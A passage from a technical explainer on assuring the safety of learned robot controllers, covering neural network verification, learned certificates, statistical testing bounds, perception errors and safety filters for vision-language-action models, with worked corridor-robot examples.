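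Linear bound propagation keeps track of this. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If the verifier replaces each neuron's output with this straight-line bound and adds the two, g cancels out, leaving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. Therefore b ≥ 2.5, and the requirement holds for every gap in the range.

In larger networks the straight lines fit less well, so the verifier cuts the input range into pieces and bounds each one separately. If it cut the toy network's range at 0.6 m, each neuron would be either always on or always off in each piece, and the bounds would be exact. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the full routine of a leading verifier. It first searches for an input that breaks the requirement, then tries a single pass of bounds, and only then splits the range, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once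 on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

The same verifier won this year's competition for such tools. The benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, show how much the difficulty of verification depends on the question. One image classifier has 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to check whether altering a given picture's pixels could change its label. In the two benchmarks on certificates for control systems, the networks had between 275 and about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the hardware.

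### Following the policy through the robot's physics

A limit on one command does not show that the robot stays safe, because each command changes the next state. Li and colleagues therefore treat the policy π and the physics f as one function,

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ))

and bound that. The verifier starts with a box of possible states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of the boxes touches an unsafe state, the robot is safe for as many ticks as the verifier computed.

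Suppose the corridor robot has a gap of 0.6 to 0.7 m and a speed of 1.4 to 1.5 m/s. Its brakes respond at once, and the toy network brakes at 2.5 to 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the gap is between 0.46 and 0.58 m and the speed is between 1.10 and 1.25 m/s, so the range of speeds has widened by half. The new box also contains combinations that no real run could produce, such as the largest gap with the highest speed, and the next step has to allow for those too. After enough steps, the boxes may include a collision even if the robot would always stop in time.

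*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls exact reachable sets intractable for robots with neural controllers and computes larger sets that contain them. An alternative is to verify the manoeuvres instead of the network. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes a method that computes in advance every state the robot can reach while following any trajectory from a fixed family, including states reached through tracking errors. The guarantee covers only trajectories in that family.

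### Learned certificates

Chained boxes look a limited time ahead. To cover all future time, engineers use a certificate, such as the Lyapunov functions that define a Simplex recovery region. For a policy that runs in ticks, the function V must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. There must also be a level ρ such that, for every state x in a chosen box with V(x) < ρ,

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is still in the box

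where x′ is the next state under the policy and κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls to 35% of its value or less within ten ticks. The robot can never leave the set and always approaches its target.

Nobody has a general recipe for finding V, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. In *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), the procedure is a loop:

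1. Train a candidate V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for states that break a condition.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

Yarbrough and colleagues build V from ReLU neurons, which divide the states into regions where V is linear. V is therefore positive throughout a region if it is positive at the corners, and the verifier then only has to handle the nonlinearity in the robot's dynamics. The search also returns a counterexample from every faulty region. In an early round on one three-variable system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds, while two other verifiers stopped after finding one.

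A barrier certificate works similarly but proves only that the robot stays out of the unsafe states. It must satisfy the barrier condition under the command the policy gives. A verified *control* barrier function proves less about the policy, because the robot still needs a filter to choose a command that satisfies the condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verified six barrier networks, the easiest in 1.7 seconds and the hardest in 36 minutes, after splitting the states into three million regions. An older solver took 635 seconds on the easiest. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification by computing the loss over whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero proves that the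 certificate is valid.

### How large a robot can engineers verify?

The table lists some of the largest systems with a complete certificate. The times include searching for the certificate and, for the drone, training the controller.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | What the proof shows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with two joints (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | 4 layers of 64 neurons | The arm settles at its target posture | 3,194 s |
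| Epidemic model (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | None | Infections die out | 77 s |
| Quadrotor drone (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | 2 layers of 32 neurons | Flight paths within a region converge | 644 s |

The arm's certificate covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target. Two of the three rival methods ran out of time on this arm, and the third failed with an error. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a certificate is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a given state refutes a certificate, but every known way of proving that no such state exists can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

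The drone comes from Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. They prove contraction, meaning that any two flight paths approach each other as long as both paths, and the shortest route between them, stay inside a given region. The proof does not show that the drone stays in that region, and some simulated flights left it before returning. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave proving that the drone stays inside, and accounting for motor limits, to future work.

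Reachable sets can be computed for systems with more variables if the sets cover only a short time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports certified sets for systems with up to 72 dimensions, along with hardware tests on manipulation and quadrotor tasks.

A factory arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, not counting those for a person beside it, and a policy that uses camera images has thousands of inputs. Kushwaha and Biron name systems with many variables, and systems whose sensors measure only part of their state, as the main obstacle for Lyapunov and barrier methods in reinforcement learning. All these proofs also depend on a model of the robot, as the proof for a safety filter does. An engineer can include a bounded disturbance as an extra input, but this makes verification harder.

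### Formal checks of two surgical policies

Some researchers have checked only whether a surgical policy's network ever outputs a particular bad command in a particular situation. This check does not require a model of the tissue.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained a simulated instrument to grasp the fat covering a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. The network received eight numbers, including the instrument's position and its distance from the target, and moved the instrument in steps of 0.5 mm. They trained one version with a penalty for leaving a safe workspace or touching an organ, and another without it. They then wrote eleven properties about the edges of the workspace. Each property required the network to rank an unsafe move below another move for every input in a range. Their verifier split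 each range until every piece either satisfied or violated the property, then added up the violating pieces.

The version with the penalty violated the properties in 3.07% of the input range on average, compared with 27.02% for the version without it, and both exposed the tumour about equally well. Nine of the eleven properties held everywhere for the version with the penalty. But the average doesn't show the result that matters most to a patient, which is that this version violated the property in 24.4% of the range on the side where the spinal column lies.

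Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That holds only if the instrument does not spend a disproportionate share of its time in the part of the range where violations occur. It rarely entered that part in 1,000 simulated episodes, but a different starting position or anatomy could change that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) adds that the policy assumes exact knowledge of where the instrument and the tissue are, so it performs poorly when the patient moves.

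Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used the second check to select policies, not only to grade them. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, they trained policies to steer a camera capsule through a simulated colon. To keep verification manageable, they reduced each image to a grid of 16 brightness values. A bright edge means the wall is close, so each of the four properties forbids steering in one direction (up, down, left or right) when that side of the image is bright and the rest is dark.

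They took the 300 best policies from ordinary reinforcement learning and the 300 best from a Lagrangian method with a budget for wall contact.

| Property | Violated by ordinary policies | Violated by constrained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up into a wall | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Do not steer down into a wall | 246 of 300 | 198 of 300 |
| Do not steer left into a wall | 80 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
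| Do not steer right into a wall | 167 of 300 | 161 of 300 |
| Policies that satisfy all four | 0 | 3 |

Both training methods produced policies that reached the end of the colon every time, so a test of task success would not have distinguished them. In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 switched a policy from a safe command to a dangerous one. The soft constraint reduced violations, but only 1% of the constrained policies met all four hard requirements, and finding them required the verifier.

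The proof for those three policies is still narrow. The properties count a region as bright above 0.8 and dark below 0.6, so none of them covers an image with a value of 0.7. They also cover only single commands, so they do not prove that the capsule never touches the wall. Both surgical studies took place entirely in simulation.

### The rule of three

For a policy too large to verify, engineers can count failures. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is compatible with any p that makes this at least 5%, and the largest such p satisfies

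(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n, at 95% confidence, after n independent trials without a failure. For 300 trials, that bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 trials would succeed less than one time in twenty. The rule gives a slightly high bound when n is small. For ten trials it gives 30%, compared with 26% from the exact formula.

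The same argument applies to operating hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, T failure-free hours show that the rate is below 3/T. Showing a rate below one per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years of continuous operation for one robot. Five hundred robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would take a year and a half. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The policy also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were one per ten million hours, it would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in the three million hours.

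The trials must be independent and resemble the robot's real work. Five hundred trips down the same empty corridor at night are closer to one trial than to five hundred. Choosing a policy because it passed its tests also weakens the evidence. If an engineer tests 300 policies that each fail in 1% of runs, about 110 of them will complete 100 runs without a failure by luck. The rule of three does not apply to a policy chosen for its clean record, so that policy needs fresh tests. Corsi and colleagues avoided this problem when they picked the three policies that passed, because a proof does not depend on luck.

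### Simulation and the search for rare failures

A thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, can cover three million simulated hours in 30 hours. The resulting bound applies to the simulated robot, and how well it holds for the real robot depends on the simulator. The air hockey policy mentioned earlier did far worse on the real table than in simulation.

Most simulated hours are uneventful, so engineers also search for failures directly. An optimiser can vary when a person steps out, how fast they move and the friction of the floor to make the smallest gap between robot and person as small as possible. This often finds a failure far sooner than random trials would, which engineers can then fix. But it does not measure how often the failure would happen, and a search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

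Importance sampling estimates a collision rate from simulations of rare encounters. Suppose someone steps out close in front of the corridor robot on one trip in 10,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 such encounters, and the robot hits the person in two. The estimated collision rate is 0.002 × 0.0001, or one collision in five million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million trips to produce as many encounters. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one-in-10,000 figure and leaves out collisions that begin in other ways.

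Another technique, splitting, breaks a rare event into stages. If one trip in 100 brings the robot within 0.5 m of a person, one in 100 of those comes within 0.2 m, and one in 100 of those ends in contact, the contact rate is one in a million. The simulator saves the states at each stage and restarts from them many times, so it needs thousands of runs instead of millions.

### Why old evidence expires

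A retrained policy is a different network with no trials of its own. Corsi and colleagues' 300 constrained policies came from the same algorithm and differed in their random starting weights, yet only three passed. Rerunning old test scenarios can show that a known failure has not come back, but three million clean hours on the old network do not count as testing for the new one. Verification also has to be repeated, which takes minutes or an hour for the systems in the table above.

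The same policy's failure rate can also change when it moves to a new site. Suppose a robot fails once in 10,000 passes through a blind corner and never elsewhere. It would fail once in a million trips in a hospital where 1% of trips pass such a corner, but once in 50,000 trips where 20% do.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers often need a limit on a network's error instead of a verdict on the whole policy. Suppose a network predicts where a person will be in half a second. Conformal prediction turns its past errors into a safety margin:

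1. Collect n new recordings that played no part in training, and measure the prediction error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin, where α is the permitted share of misses.

With 99 recordings and α = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next person's behaviour comes from the same source as the recordings, the error for that person is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time. This holds regardless of how the network works or how the errors are distributed.

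The result is a chance constraint with p = 0.95. A stricter p requires more data, with at least 9,999 recordings for α = 0.0001 and 999,999 for α = 0.000001. The guarantee is also an average over everyone, so the 95% figure can still hold if 2% of the people in a corridor use wheelchairs and the network misjudges all of them.

The assumption about the source fails when the workplace changes. For example, the recordings may come from the day shift while the robot works nights. The robot can also cause the change, because people who have learned that it gives way may start to walk closer to it.

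### The scenario approach

The scenario approach uses random samples to choose a design and certify it at the same time. An engineer draws N scenarios, each with its own load, floor and pedestrian, and picks the best design that respects the limit in all of them. If the problem is convex and the design has d adjustable numbers, the probability that the chosen design violates the limit in more than a share ε of new scenarios is at most

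the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With one adjustable number, such as an extra stopping distance, the sum is just (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the rule of three returns: 299 scenarios are enough for ε = 1% at 95% confidence. With ten adjustable numbers, the engineer needs about 1,600, because a more flexible design can fit the peculiarities of the sample.

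A neural network has thousands of parameters and its training is not convex, so this formula cannot certify the network. Engineers can instead freeze the network and use the method to set a few margins around it. The result is again a chance constraint, which holds only if future scenarios come from the same distribution as the sample.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it can support | What can invalidate it |
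|---|---|---|
| Chained bounds | No violation for a set time, from any state in a region | Physics or disturbances outside the model |
| Verified certificate | No violation at any time, from any state in a set | The same |
| Input-output property | The network never gives a certain command for certain inputs | A dangerous situation that the property leaves out |
| Clean real-world trials | A failure rate below about 3/n | A new policy, a new site or trials that are too alike |
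| Rare-event simulation | An estimate of a very small failure rate | Wrong physics or wrong frequencies |
| Conformal prediction | An error margin that holds for a stated share of cases | People or conditions unlike the recordings |
| Scenario approach | A design that respects the limit in a stated share of scenarios | Conditions unlike the sample |

Only the first two rows can support a hard constraint on the robot's motion, and only for robots much simpler than most of those in use. For a larger system, engineers can divide the task. They might prove that a small braking network commands full braking whenever the gap it receives is too short, and use trials to measure how often the vision network that supplies the gap is wrong. If the vision network misses one person in 10,000, the braking proof does not protect that person.

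## Perception errors and limits that nobody wrote down

Like the braking network above, a safety filter needs a measured state, such as the distance to the nearest person, and a written constraint on that state. A vision-language-action model supplies neither. It turns camera images and an instruction such as "bring the cup to bed four" directly into motion commands, without listing the objects in the room or the things the robot must not do. To add a filter to such a model, engineers have to build a second perception system and write the limits themselves.

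### Learning from safe examples is not enough

Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Even if those recordings contain only safe motion, the model may still move unsafely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested this in simulation by training eight such models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. When the robot had to work around a human hand holding an object, the best model, π0.5, completed 51% to 59% of episodes without a violation, depending on the difficulty level.

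Most of its failures were not collisions, but at the hardest level it collided in 10.0% of episodes. With 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, it collided in 12.7%, so ten times as much data reduced collisions by only about a fifth. A conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything had no collisions.

### When the measured position is wrong

The corridor robot needs 0.525 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. Suppose its camera places a person 0.2 m further away than they are. The filter commands full braking at a measured gap of 0.525 m, when the true gap is 0.325 m, and the robot hits the person at about 1.1 m/s. The proof behind the filter is still correct, but it assumed an accurate measurement. To restore the guarantee, the filter has to brake while

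measured gap ≥ vτ + v²/(2a) + e

still holds, where e is the largest possible error. With e = 0.2 m, the robot brakes at a measured gap of 0.725 m. If the camera happens to err by 0.2 m in the other direction, the robot stops 0.4 m short of the person.

A late frame has a similar effect. If an image arrives 0.2 s later than the calculation allows for, the robot has moved another 0.3 m, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s has moved another 0.32 m. The robot can correct for its own movement with its wheel sensors, but e has to cover the person's movement.

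No value of e covers a missed detection, because the filter then calculates as if the corridor were empty. At ten frames a second, the robot travels 0.15 m for each frame the detector misses. A person crouching in dark clothes looks much the same in every frame, so the detector may miss them during the robot's whole approach. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 1% of frames would miss five in a row only once in ten billion times.

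Even a perfect detector cannot find a person behind a shelf. If someone steps out 0.4 m ahead and stands still, the robot hits them at about 0.87 m/s. The filter therefore has to treat the edge of the visible area as a place where a person may appear. The robot must slow to 1.28 m/s beforehand to stop within 0.4 m, or to 0.84 m/s to stop within 0.2 m.

### What the remedies cost

Adding 0.2 m of margin on each side of a robot widens every passage it needs by 0.4 m. The margin also has to cover the maximum error, which is much harder to establish than a typical one. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that its camera system located stationary objects with a median error of 21 mm. Half of the errors were larger, and the median sets no upper limit on them.

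A second sensor should work differently from the first, just as redundant stop circuits should. For example, a safety-rated laser scanner can back up a camera. If each independently misses one person in 1,000, both miss one person in a million. But if the scanner misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000. Both might miss someone lying under a blanket, below the scanner's beam. The robot also has to stop for false alarms from either sensor.

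A robot that stops whenever its detector is uncertain loses working time. At ten ticks a second, a detector that is uncertain in 1% of ticks would stop the robot every ten seconds on average. Designers can have the robot wait for several uncertain ticks in a row before stopping, but then it reacts later to a real fault.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a cautious filter for a robot arm controlled by a learned model. The filter uses the model's internal attention to identify the object the arm is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. If the signal is unclear, it treats that object as an obstacle too, and if it finds no safe command, it makes an emergency stop. On long tasks with stationary obstacles, the arm completed 49% and 35% of episodes at two difficulty levels with the filter, compared with 58.5% and 47% without it. On several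 shorter tasks, it completed more episodes with the filter.

### Safety layers under robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is one that engineers can adapt to many tasks and robots with little extra training. Most vision-language-action models are intended to be foundation models. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, May 2025) applies ATACOM, which converts any policy output into motion along a constraint surface, to two such models. The first, π0, sent 15 commands a second to a real arm that picked up objects and put them in a box. ATACOM recalculated its safety correction 60 times a second.

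Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every run was safe, and the average time for a successful run rose only from 23 to 25 seconds. The success rate fell somewhat on the two harder tasks but rose on the easiest, because the arm could line up its grasp better when it didn't hit the table. The second model, Octo, played simulated air hockey. Without the layer, it broke the limits even though it had learned from safe demonstrations. With the layer, it broke none in 500 episodes at each stage of training.

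The method assumes engineers know the constraints and can write them as smooth functions of the robot's state. In the obstacle tests, the researchers drew the boxes around the objects themselves so that the positions would be reliable. The results therefore show how well the layer works after people have done much of the perception and all of the specification.

In 2026, Park and colleagues tested a filter that automates more of that work by locating every object again at each step. In simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the robot collided in an average of 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with a filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it, and 27% with theirs. The updates take 49 ms of each 50 ms control cycle on a powerful workstation. The filter protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit something.

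Agarwal used a filter to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm of an arm driven by π0.5 away from hazards. A vision-language model names the hazard, a detector finds it, and a tracker follows it in the camera image. The simulated tests covered a stationary hazard and five kinds of hazard motion. Across all six, the share of episodes with a collision, defined as the hazard being moved by more than 1 mm, fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, while the share of completed tasks barely changed. The share in which the robot itself touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

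One set of simulations, in which the hazard moved 30 cm away, compared different levels of perception.

| What the filter knew about the hazard | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Estimated shape and starting position | 30.3% |
| Estimated shape, position tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.2% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.4% |

Better perception helped, but 18.4% is still far from meeting a hard limit. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the other parts will move. If it finds no safe command, it executes the model's original one, whereas Park and colleagues' filter would stop. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and does not guarantee it.

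In 6 of the 624 episodes, the system misnamed the hazard and guarded a different object. The mistake did not show in the overall collision rate, which was the same as with the correct name.

### From written rules to checks

A rule against hitting people is geometric, so once the robot knows where everyone is, it can check its distance from each person against a minimum. To follow the rule "Do not carry scalding liquid over a patient", the robot must also recognise that a cup contains liquid, that the liquid is hot, that the cup is open and that the shape under the blanket is a person.

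The contents also affect which manoeuvres are safe. If the corridor robot carries an open pot and brakes at 3 m/s², the liquid's surface tilts by about 17 degrees, even without sloshing. Braking at 1 m/s² reduces the tilt to 6 degrees, but the robot then needs 1.275 m to stop. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 s to stop and the tilt fell from 22.3 to 5.3 degrees.

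Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, tried to automate the step from written regulations to checks. In their system, from April 2026, a language model reads ISO 13849-1 during the design stage and proposes a rule for engineers to verify:

distance ≥ v_max × T + 1.5 × d_brake

Here v_max is the highest relative speed between person and robot, T is the delay from image to decision, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. While the robot works, two small computers detect people in camera images and apply the rule independently, without the language model.

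The longest delay Huang and colleagues measured in 10,000 cycles was 57.66 ms. If a late frame pushes a cycle past its time limit, their system stops the robot. The system detected a stalled processor in 2 ms but took 2 s to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A corridor robot relying on that sensor alone would travel 3 m in those 2 s. The system is meant as a path towards performance level d, and Huang and colleagues do not claim certification. They measured delays and hardware faults but did not measure how often the detectors miss a person.

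The rule also shows how a reliable check can enforce an inadequate limit. It requires 0.74 m between the corridor robot and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes half a second to brake from 1.5 m/s. The person walks another 0.8 m in that time, but the rule allows less than 0.2 m for this movement. If the two start 0.74 m apart, they meet while the robot is still moving at about 0.9 m/s, even if its brakes respond at once. The usual separation formula includes the person's movement during braking.

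Huang and colleagues tested separate networks for rules about meaning, using a workstation. Each score was the probability that a network ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores averaged 0.68 for unusual objects and 0.75 for unusual behaviour.

### Statistical protection or a narrower workplace

These scores support the view that, for now, robots can handle semantic hazards only statistically. Cui and colleagues provide further evidence from a test in which they showed two models an image and an instruction and counted how often each refused hazardous requests. One model refused 80% of openly malicious requests but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. The other refused 56% and 36%, respectively. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a semantic filter, in which the remaining failures came from misreading the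 situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place. The filter reliably enforced correct boundaries, so better control theory would not have prevented those failures.

The opposing view is that engineers can turn many of these hazards back into hard constraints by restricting the task and the workplace. In *CT-SAFR*, Temel (2026) argues that engineers can completely specify the physical constraints in advance in structured places such as warehouses. Temel's system checks plans from a language model that directs a simulated warehouse robot. One layer enforces fixed rules, such as keeping 1.5 m from an active worker and 0.8 m from a stationary one. Another has the model generate five plans and checks them for agreement.

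The fixed geometric rules and two further layers together reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 18.3% to 2.4%. Without the fixed rules the share was 9.2%, and without the statistical agreement check it was 12.7%. Temel's results therefore only partly support the case for a narrower workplace, since the agreement check contributed more than the fixed rules. Even the distance rule depends on recognising whether a worker is active. An engineer could remove that dependence by requiring robots to stay 1.5 m from everyone, but they would then make more detours.

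A hospital could treat the scalding liquid in the same way. Staff would load drinks only into a locked, insulated compartment, with a switch that prevents the robot from driving while the lid is open. The robot then doesn't have to recognise a hot drink, and a safety-rated controller can check the switch. But the robot could not hand a patient an open cup, so the hospital would lose some of the benefit of a general-purpose model. It would also have to prevent staff from putting a cup on top of the robot, or at least forbid it.

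Restricting the workplace only removes hazards that someone has thought of. Tsai and colleagues imagine a household robot moving a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The arm stays away from the pitcher but still pulls it off the table. A factory can keep loose cords out of a robot's cell, but a hospital ward has infusion lines, chargers and visitors' bags, and a home is even less orderly. The second position is strongest in a closed cell and weakens as the robot moves into places its owner does not control. Where a semantic mistake could seriously injure someone, restricting the task is the better choice today, because none of the recognition results above comes close to the failure rates that safety functions require.

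The largest survey of industrial readiness, *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), also gives little reason to rely on the models themselves. It assessed 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. The best, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12% of the criteria. Only 11 models (3.4%) met even one criterion on safety and compliance. Among the 50 highest-rated models, 22% did.

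A language model made these judgements from the published papers, with instructions to reject anything the paper did not clearly support. In a check on three models, it missed 22.6% of the criteria that a human expert accepted, so the overall scores are probably somewhat low, but for Gemini Robotics 1.5 the expert also counted 18. Many of the 149 criteria concern flexibility, such as coping with new sensors or tasks, which a robot in a fixed cell may not need. A low score therefore does not rule out using such a model in a factory, but protection would have to come from the cell's layout, the rated sensors and a short list of physical limits.
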